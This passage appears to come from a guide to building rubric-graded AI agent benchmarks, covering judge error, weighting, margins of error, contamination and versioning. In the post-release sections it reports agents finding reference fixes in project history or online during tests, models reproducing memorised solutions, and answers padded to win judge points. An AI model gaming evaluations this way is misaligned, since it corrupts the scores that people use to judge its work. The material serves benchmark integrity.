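Errors that recur across attempts are more harmful than errors that vary from run to run. Suppose the 5% is the chance that an item is worded so that it fails every correct answer. About 58% of tasks would then contain at least one such item, and no system could pass them. Even a perfect system would score about 42%, no matter how many times it was run.

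An attempt that misses one or more gates gets through only if each of those gates gives a false pass, so an attempt that misses just one needs only one error. The judge of the invoice memos wrongly failed 4% of met requirements and wrongly passed 30% of unmet ones. If all seven memo requirements had to pass and the errors were independent, a perfect memo would pass 75% of the time, and a memo with one fault would pass 23% of the time.

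*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) uses extra grading to reduce false passes. The benchmark uses simulations based on real laboratory records to test whether agents can design experiments. An attempt scores 0 if it misses any core item. When the judge gives a core item full credit, two more calls check it, and the item fails if either call rejects it. At the invoice judge's error rates, three independent checks would cut false passes from 30% to about 3% but raise false fails from 4% to about 12%. A real judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so both changes would be smaller. The method makes sense when a false pass does more harm than a false fail.

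The opposite remedy is to tolerate a few misses. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to build financial spreadsheets from scratch and grades each spreadsheet on up to 126 criteria, most of them with a model judge. To pass, a spreadsheet must have the right final figures and may miss at most one "ultra important" criterion, two "highly important" ones, three "important" ones and two that are "not absolutely crucial". On 12 spreadsheets that experts also graded, the judge failed 1.82% of the criteria that the experts considered met.

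Poeltl and colleagues used this error rate to calculate how often a perfect spreadsheet would pass. For each level of importance, they found the probability that the judge makes no more false fails than the rule allows, and multiplied the four probabilities to get 94.6%. If the rule allowed no fails, a perfect spreadsheet would have to pass all 109 judged criteria in the full rubric, which would happen only about 14% of the time. However, a spreadsheet with real faults can also pass under this rule. The judge missed 11.1% of the faults that the experts found, so Poeltl and colleagues describe the pass rate as an upper bound on the share of acceptable spreadsheets.

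### What an average can hide

An average is much less sensitive to one wrong verdict than a grade that requires every item to pass. With 17 equally weighted items, a false fail lowers an attempt's score by about 6 percentage points instead of reducing it to zero. At a 5% false fail rate, perfect work averages 95%, and across 60 tasks the random part of the error is less than one percentage point.

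An average score can hide how much of the work is usable. On MyPCBench, where agents run errands on a simulated personal computer, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% of the rubric points but met every criterion on only 55.4% of the tasks. For the smaller model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the figures were 42.5% and 7.6%. The six models that Jang and colleagues tested rank in the same order on both measures, so the choice of measure matters little for comparing them, but someone who wants to know how often an errand will need no correction needs the second one.

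An agent may also earn part of the score without doing any work. An agent that returned an MBABench workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and formatting that the input file already has. In the invoice task, an empty workbook with no memo would meet a third of the requirements and earn 4 of 20 points under the deduction rule. Builders who publish an average should publish the score of an empty attempt next to it.

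Counting errors separately from omissions makes an average more informative. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) gives one point for a met criterion, half a point for a partly met one, zero for an omission and minus half a point for an error. One reply met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored (1 + 1.5) / 7, or 35.7%. If the three omissions had been errors, it would have scored 14.3%.

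### Where the weights come from

In most expert-written rubrics, the people who write the criteria also decide how much each one counts. In FrontierCode, for example, maintainers weight the criteria for their own projects.

Some benchmarks avoid choosing weights by giving every item the same number of points, as *MA-Bench* (2026) does for plans that language models write. The weight of each requirement then depends on how many items the author split it into. With equal points, the invoice memo accounts for seven of twelve items, or 58% of the score. Splitting the explanation of the largest mismatch into its three parts raises that to nine of fourteen, or 64%, although the memo is no more important than before. Poeltl and colleagues avoid this by giving each category of criteria a fixed share of the score, however many criteria it contains.

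Related items can also count one mistake several times. An agent that misreads a payment may get both the workbook's totals and the memo's unpaid total wrong, and lose 6 points for one mistake. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* shows mathematically that adding informative criteria keeps reducing the error of a weighted sum if the criteria are uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the weights have to account for the correlation.

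An expert panel can check the weights before anyone runs the benchmark. Aich and colleagues suggest calculating the share of total points assigned to items the panel considers essential. If the accountants considered the five gating requirements essential, that share would be 16 of 25 points, or 64%. If the share is low, a system could earn a high score from inessential items.

### Testing whether the ranking depends on the weights

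When a score combines two halves, a short calculation shows how much the weight matters. Suppose system X leads on the code half by a margin d_P, and system Y leads on the judged half by a margin d_J. X comes out ahead if the weight on code is greater than

$$w^* = \frac{d_J}{d_P + d_J}$$

In DuMateBench, OpenCode ranks first on code checks and last on the judge's score among the five agents that ran on the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

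| Agent | Code checks | Judge's score | Final score (30% code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.863 | 0.823 | 0.835 |
| Hermes | 0.852 | 0.810 | 0.822 |
| Claude Code | 0.837 | 0.792 | 0.805 |
| OpenCode | 0.872 | 0.772 | 0.802 |
| OpenClaw | 0.809 | 0.780 | 0.789 |

OpenCode leads Claude Code by 0.035 on code checks and trails it by 0.020 on the judge's score, so it would overtake Claude Code at a code weight of about 36%. Niu and colleagues use 30%, but 40% would also be reasonable. OpenCode would need a code weight of about 85% to overtake DuMate. The choice of weights therefore affects which system ranks third but hardly affects which ranks first.

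When a score has many separate weights, the builder can draw several thousand random sets of weights from the range the experts consider reasonable and count how often each pair of systems switches order in the ranking. This requires no new grading if the verdicts have been stored.

A simpler test is to remove a group of criteria and rescore. Koc and colleagues did this with ShellBench, removing the criteria about naming sources and avoiding outdated information. Pass rates rose considerably, from 62.5% to 74.7% for GPT-6 Astra, but no model moved more than one place. The ranking of the five harnesses, the software through which a model reads files and takes actions, changed more. Codex rose from fourth to first, but only 0.2 percentage points had separated the top four, so their original order meant little.

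### Missing and ambiguous verdicts

A verdict can be missing because the judge couldn't decide, its reply was unreadable, the agent never produced the file, or the testing software crashed. The builder needs to set a rule for each case before seeing any results.

| Benchmark | What is missing or unclear | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| ShellBench | A criterion is ambiguous and none fails | The attempt doesn't pass |
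| DuMateBench | The judge can't assess a criterion | Zero for the criterion |
| DuMateBench | The agent didn't produce an expected file | Zero for the file |
| sudo L7 | The judge marks a criterion as partly met | The criterion counts as missed |
| sudo L7 | The attempt crashes or reaches the time limit | Discard it and run it again |
| MA-Bench | The judge's reply has the wrong format | Reject it and grade again |

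When the judge can't tell whether a criterion applies, scoring it zero is strict if the criterion earns points but generous if it deducts them, because the system avoids the penalty even if the fault is there. A builder who uses both kinds of criteria should decide separately how to score unclear cases for each.

The format of the judge's reply can also create a hidden default. In *MA-Bench*, the judge lists only the items that a plan fails, and every unlisted item counts as passed, so the plan gets credit for any requirement the judge forgets. The shortest accepted list had 13 items, so the judge wasn't returning empty lists, but it could still have overlooked a few items. Requiring a verdict on every item avoids the problem.

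Rerunning an attempt is fair if the reason for doing so had nothing to do with the agent. Wan and Zhu discard a run if, for example, their simulated laboratory reveals the answer or rejects a reasonable experiment. They discarded 44 of 875 runs and found no sign that this happened more often to some agents than to others. sudo L7 also gives another chance to an agent that needs more than five hours for a hard task, which is harder to defend because it may hide a real weakness.

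How a benchmark scores missing results often makes no practical difference. In ShellBench, for example, only 11 of 53,100 attempts ended without a clear result. When more results are missing, the benchmark's builder can publish two scores, one that counts every missing result as a fail and one that counts it as a pass. With 90 passes, 84 fails and 6 missing results, the score lies between 50% and 53.3%.

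### Putting an interval on the score

A score from a limited number of tasks is an estimate, so it needs a margin of error. In sudo L7, each model makes three attempts at each of 60 tasks, 180 in total. If a model passes a share p of them, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)(1 + 2\rho)}{180}}$$

The correlation ρ measures how similar a model's results are across attempts at the same task. If every task is equally hard for the model, ρ is 0 and the 180 attempts are independent. At a pass rate of 50%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/180), or 7.3 percentage points. If the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others, ρ is 1. The second and third attempts add no information, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/60), or 12.7 points. If ρ is 0.5, the margin is 10.3 points.

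Heiner and colleagues calculated both extremes because the public leaderboard has only one pass rate per model. A builder who has the results for each task doesn't need to guess ρ and can bootstrap over whole tasks, as described for agreement studies. A builder with money for more runs should usually add tasks rather than attempts per task, because if ρ is 1, the formula gives a margin of 12.7 points even with a hundred attempts per task.

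The margin is wider for a difference between two models than for one model's score. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 32.2%, a gap of 20.0 points that exceeds even the cautious margin of 17.3. But the 6.1 points between first and third place are within the optimistic margin of 10.3, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. Of the 171 pairs of models on the leaderboard, 78 differ by more than their cautious margin.

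These margins are calculated as if the two models had faced different tasks. Comparing the models task by task usually gives a narrower margin, because a task that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other. Wan and Zhu did this with 52 tasks and found a clear difference in 66 of the 75 pairs of systems whose average scores were at least 10 points apart.

Reporting the best of several results biases the score upward, and the margin doesn't include this bias. Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and publish the score from its best level. If two levels are equally good and their averages have independent standard errors of 2 points, the higher average will exceed the true score by about 1.1 points on average. Models with more levels get a larger advantage.

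### Adding the grading error

sudo L7's interval covers the choice of tasks and the luck of individual attempts. It doesn't cover systematic grading error. Random slips by the judge make the results of different attempts vary more, so a bootstrap includes some of their effect. But if the judge is consistently too strict about truthful reporting, the whole interval is in the wrong place, and nothing in the results will reveal it.

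Grading the same attempts again measures the random part of grading error. Poeltl and colleagues graded 90 attempts three times each, and an attempt's score varied with a standard deviation of 3.0 points out of 100. For the average score over the benchmark's 101 tasks, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points. The pass verdicts differed in only 1.5% of comparisons between two gradings, partly because most attempts fail clearly.

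A second judge can reveal part of the systematic error. When Poeltl and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1, scores fell by 1.9 points on average, several times the random error. The gap between the two leading agents in that test hardly changed (11.3 points with one judge and 11.6 with the other). The difference between the agents' scores is therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves. The two judges may share a bias, though, so the systematic error may be larger than this test shows.

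Human grades can be used to correct a score as well as to widen its margin of error. Suppose a system passes 50% of its attempts at 60 tasks, and engineers grade one randomly chosen attempt per task without seeing the judge's verdicts. They reject six attempts that the judge passed and accept two that it failed. The corrected pass rate is 50% − 6/60 + 2/60, or about 43%. The correction has a 95% margin of about 9 points because it depends on only eight changed verdicts. Combining this with the sampling margin of 12.7 points, as if the two were independent, gives √(12.7² + 9.1²), or about 16 points either side of 43%. A bootstrap that redraws whole tasks, each with both sets of verdicts, avoids assuming independence.

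## Keeping scores sound after release

A benchmark's scores can be accurate at launch but misleading a year later, because they can change without a matching change in the quality of the work. Solutions may enter the training data of new models, or an agent may find them online during the test. Developers may train on similar tasks and rubrics. Answers may get longer because longer answers meet more criteria. If the company behind the judge model withdraws it, a different model has to grade new systems.

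### Solutions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from public software projects, which AI companies also use as training data. OpenAI first noticed signs of a leak when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had identified as almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 guessed in its written reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer with only the description would probably have failed. An unfair test can therefore favour models that have seen more of a project's later history.

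OpenAI then searched for leaks systematically. For every task, it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the task description, tests and reference solution, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much new, task-specific information the responses contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its questions.

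All three models reproduced part of a task or its solution. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced details of the description and the fix, including the right line numbers. Opus 4.5 recalled word for word a four-line change to the astronomy library Astropy, along with a code comment. From part of one sentence, GPT-5.2 produced the two lines that fix a Django login function. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the lines too early in the function, where they would block anyone whose username arrives under a different field name.

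These examples prove that solutions leaked, but they don't show how much the leak raised scores. OpenAI says that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't publish how much more likely or how many tasks each model had seen. The same search on SWE-Bench Pro found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete solution word for word.

### Solutions within reach during the test

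A model that has not memorised the answer may still be able to look it up. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents an old version of a public project, and the real fix exists in the project's later history. In its own test runs, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, found agents using this history or searching online for the corrected code. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the agent now gets a copy of the project without its history, which the software restores only for grading, and that the test environment blocks GitHub.

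CAIS warns that stronger models may find other ways around the test, and that the official copies of the benchmark may still lack these repairs. Two laboratories can therefore both report a SWE-Bench Pro score when only one has made the repairs.

Blocking known sites leaves the rest of the internet open. sudo L7 is stricter and lets the agent connect only to the model that runs it. According to Epoch AI, FrontierCode 1.1 allows legitimate internet use but gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. This is closer to how programmers work, but it depends on catching every violation.

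### Training on expert rubrics

Developers can use a rubric for training as well as testing. The model answers a prompt, a judge grades the answer, and training raises the probability of answers that meet more criteria. Mehta and colleagues studied this with ComplexConstraints, which has 75 public test prompts and a separate set of 1,000 training prompts, each with 10 to 40 expert-written criteria. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on about 900 of the training prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5 mini was the judge, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

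| Test | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | Criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF, Meta's test of following instructions | Tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations | Tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% |

On the held-out prompts, the trained model nearly matched an untrained model about 60 times its size, which met 73.9% of the criteria. The largest gain, from 23.6% to 45.7%, was on MultiChallenge's tests of whether a model keeps following an instruction over several turns, although every training prompt had only one turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep track of many requirements at once.

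That is plausible, but both outside tests also use rubrics and model judges, so a model that had only learned to write in a way judges accept could improve on them too. The team's other experiment is harder to explain this way. The team trained GLM 4.6, a much larger model, on CoreCraft, a simulated company where agents handle customer support. Its score rose from 25.4% to 36.8% on held-out CoreCraft tasks, and from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of tau2-bench. The retail part relies heavily on checks of the final database, which a model can't pass just by writing in a way judges accept.

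The ComplexConstraints figures come from a single training run, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. The team read a sample of answers from before and after training and found no systematic decline in quality, but it didn't ask independent experts to rate the answers.

Training also makes small errors in a judge more harmful, because the model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Mehta and colleagues' rubric writers therefore edit a response so that the correct verdict changes, then check that the judge's verdict changes too. In one case, the judge failed a poem for using alliteration because it contained "his heart", so the rubric writer had to define alliteration more narrowly.

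A higher average can also hide damage. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model based on Kimi K2.6, whose low HealthBench scores came mostly from omissions in its replies. Training to fix these raised its score from 0.503 to 0.601 on HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, and from 0.222 to 0.332 on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset of the original. But scores on a "degraded subset" of conversations fell by 0.252 and 0.508, and the developers discarded that version. If they chose the subset because its scores had fallen, as the name suggests, these figures exaggerate the harm. A later attempt, with cleaner examples and shorter training, reached 0.634 and 0.372 on the two benchmarks.

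All these figures are rubric scores, so they don't show whether doctors would prefer the new answers. To find out, a maintainer can have experts compare answers from an older and a newer model without seeing the rubric. If the rubric score has risen but the experts have no preference, the extra points probably don't measure quality.

### HealthBench's length adjustment

Some of the points that a model gains may come from length alone, so HealthBench Professional has a length-adjusted score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes another medical model, gives the formula:

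$$s_{\text{adjusted}} = s - c(\ell - 2000)$$

Here s is the ordinary score on a scale where 1 is full marks, and ℓ is the length of the final answer in characters. A reply of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains points. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional, so every extra 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points out of 100. KMed-31B's developers use a larger constant for HealthBench Hard, where every extra 500 characters lowers the score by 3.92 points.

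The adjustment can reverse a ranking. In the table, the adjusted scores and average lengths come from *KMed-31B Technical Report*, and the formula gives the approximate scores before adjustment.

| Test | Model | Average length | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | KMed-31B | 4,100 | 42 | 25.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,700 | 39 | 41.2 |
| HealthBench Professional | KMed-31B | 4,400 | 50 | 43.1 |
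| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,100 | 62 | 59.1 |

On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B leads by about 3 points before the adjustment and trails by 16 after it. Whether that is fair depends on what the extra characters contain, but the formula penalizes a useful warning as much as repetition of the same length.

The length penalty is also too small to stop a model from gaining points by writing longer replies. In the insulin example, addressing the patient's fear of needles earns 6 of 22 points, or about 27 out of 100. At the HealthBench Professional penalty rate, a reply could add more than 9,000 characters to earn those points and still score slightly higher. The penalty discourages padding that meets no criterion, but it still rewards covering every possible topic in the hope of meeting one more.

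The order of the calculation also affects scores. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of AI systems for healthcare, adjusts each reply's score for length before averaging and limits only the final average to the reporting range. A worthless reply of 6,000 characters scores about −0.12. If the software raised negative scores to zero before averaging, it would not penalize the padding in that reply.

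Fixing the reference length at 2,000 characters, rather than using the median length of the tested models' answers, keeps old scores the same when new models join the comparison.

### When the benchmark itself changes

Maintainers often have good reasons to revise a benchmark, but a revision can change what its score means. Surge AI launched sudo L7 in October 2026. By mid-November, it had reworded about half of the requests, mostly to change their tone, and tidied the wording of the rubrics and the grader's instructions. It had also switched from grading one attempt three times to grading three attempts once each. Heiner and colleagues therefore report only scores from the current leaderboard.

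The new procedure makes better use of three gradings. Grading three attempts once each shows how much the agent's work varies and can narrow the margin of error, whereas grading one attempt three times only reduces the judge's noise.

The change could also have shifted the scores, depending on how the benchmark combined the three gradings. For example, if the judge wrongly fails good work 10% of the time, that work passes 90% of the time with one grading and about 97% of the time with a majority vote of three independent gradings. A model's score could therefore fall by about seven points even if the quality of its work stayed the same.

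FrontierCode changed much more between versions 1.1 and 2.0. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes tasks from 55% more repositories, with 43% more blocking criteria. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. All eight models that Cognition lists under both versions score 9.1 to 26.5 points lower on the new one.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
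|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. Comparing Opus 5.5's 45.5% on version 2.0 with Muse Wonder's 47.0% on version 1.1 would suggest that Muse Wonder is slightly better, although Opus 5.5 scores higher on both versions. No fixed correction can convert one version's scores into the other's, because the ranking also changes, with SWE-2 falling from third of the eight to sixth. Epoch AI rightly lists the two versions as separate benchmarks.

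Part of the drop probably comes from the blocking criteria. If a model passes each blocking criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes all the criteria in a set of seven about 70% of the time, but in a set of ten about 60% of the time.

Smaller revisions should be documented too. When METR (2026) updated the tasks it uses to estimate the length of jobs AI agents can complete, it acknowledged that the new set measured a slightly different quantity, but considered the better tasks worth the change.

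The agent software can matter as much as the tasks. Using the same simple command-line agent for every model, CAIS measured 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50.5% for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The developers reported 53.4% for Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for GPT-5.4, which reverses the order. Each score therefore needs to include the name and version of both the agent software and the benchmark.

### A maintenance routine

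A maintainer should keep the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings fixed, and plan for the developer to withdraw the model. While the old judge and its replacement are both available, the maintainer can run them on the same attempts, and use a fixed set of human-labelled items to check which judge is closer to the experts. The maintainer should rerun the judge on these items after every change to the judge, its prompt or the rubric, and shouldn't use them for tuning.

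In the agreement study of the invoice memos, the judge made 30 errors on 276 labelled items. Suppose its replacement also makes 30:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Met requirements wrongly failed | 8 of 202 | 20 of 202 |
| Unmet requirements wrongly passed | 22 of 74 | 10 of 74 |
| Overall accuracy | 89% | 89% |
| Score of an agent that truly meets 80% of requirements | 83% | 75% |

The two judges are equally accurate, but the agent's score drops eight points when the new judge replaces the old one. A maintainer who checked only overall accuracy would expect the score to stay the same and might conclude that the agent had become worse.

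How much work a revision requires depends on what changed:

| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The pass rule or the weights | Recalculate the scores from the stored verdicts |
| The rubric, a code check or the judge | Grade the stored attempts again |
| The request, the tools, the time limit or the agent software | Run new attempts |

To regrade an attempt, the maintainer needs the transcript, the files and, if the judge runs the agent's code, a working copy of the environment. Old attempts can't show how an agent would have answered a reworded request.

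Private tasks help detect leaks. Before launch, the maintainer randomly divides the tasks into a public and a private set, then compares each new model's results on the two. A model that does much better on the public set may have seen those tasks in training. But the comparison needs many tasks. At pass rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points even with 190 tasks in each set.

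For the public set, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique text that lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. Both work only if developers cooperate. But if every task is private, outsiders can't look for faults. Engineers could audit SWE-Bench Pro because its tasks were public. A maintainer with a private set can let a few outside reviewers inspect it under an agreement not to share the tasks.

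Audits should also continue after release. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI points out that better models make flawed tasks easier to find. The reviewers should examine surprising passes as well as failures, since OpenAI first noticed the leaked solutions through an unexpected success.

Finally, the maintainer publishes a change log and puts a version number next to every score. For the invoice benchmark, the log might begin like this:

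| Version | Change | What the company redid | Comparable with earlier scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Launch | Nothing | – |
| 1.1 | New judge, because the old one was no longer available | Regraded all stored attempts | Only with the regraded scores |
| 1.2 | False claims now cost more points | Recalculated all scores | Only with the recalculated scores |
| 2.0 | The request now sets a word limit for the memo | Ran every current agent again | No |
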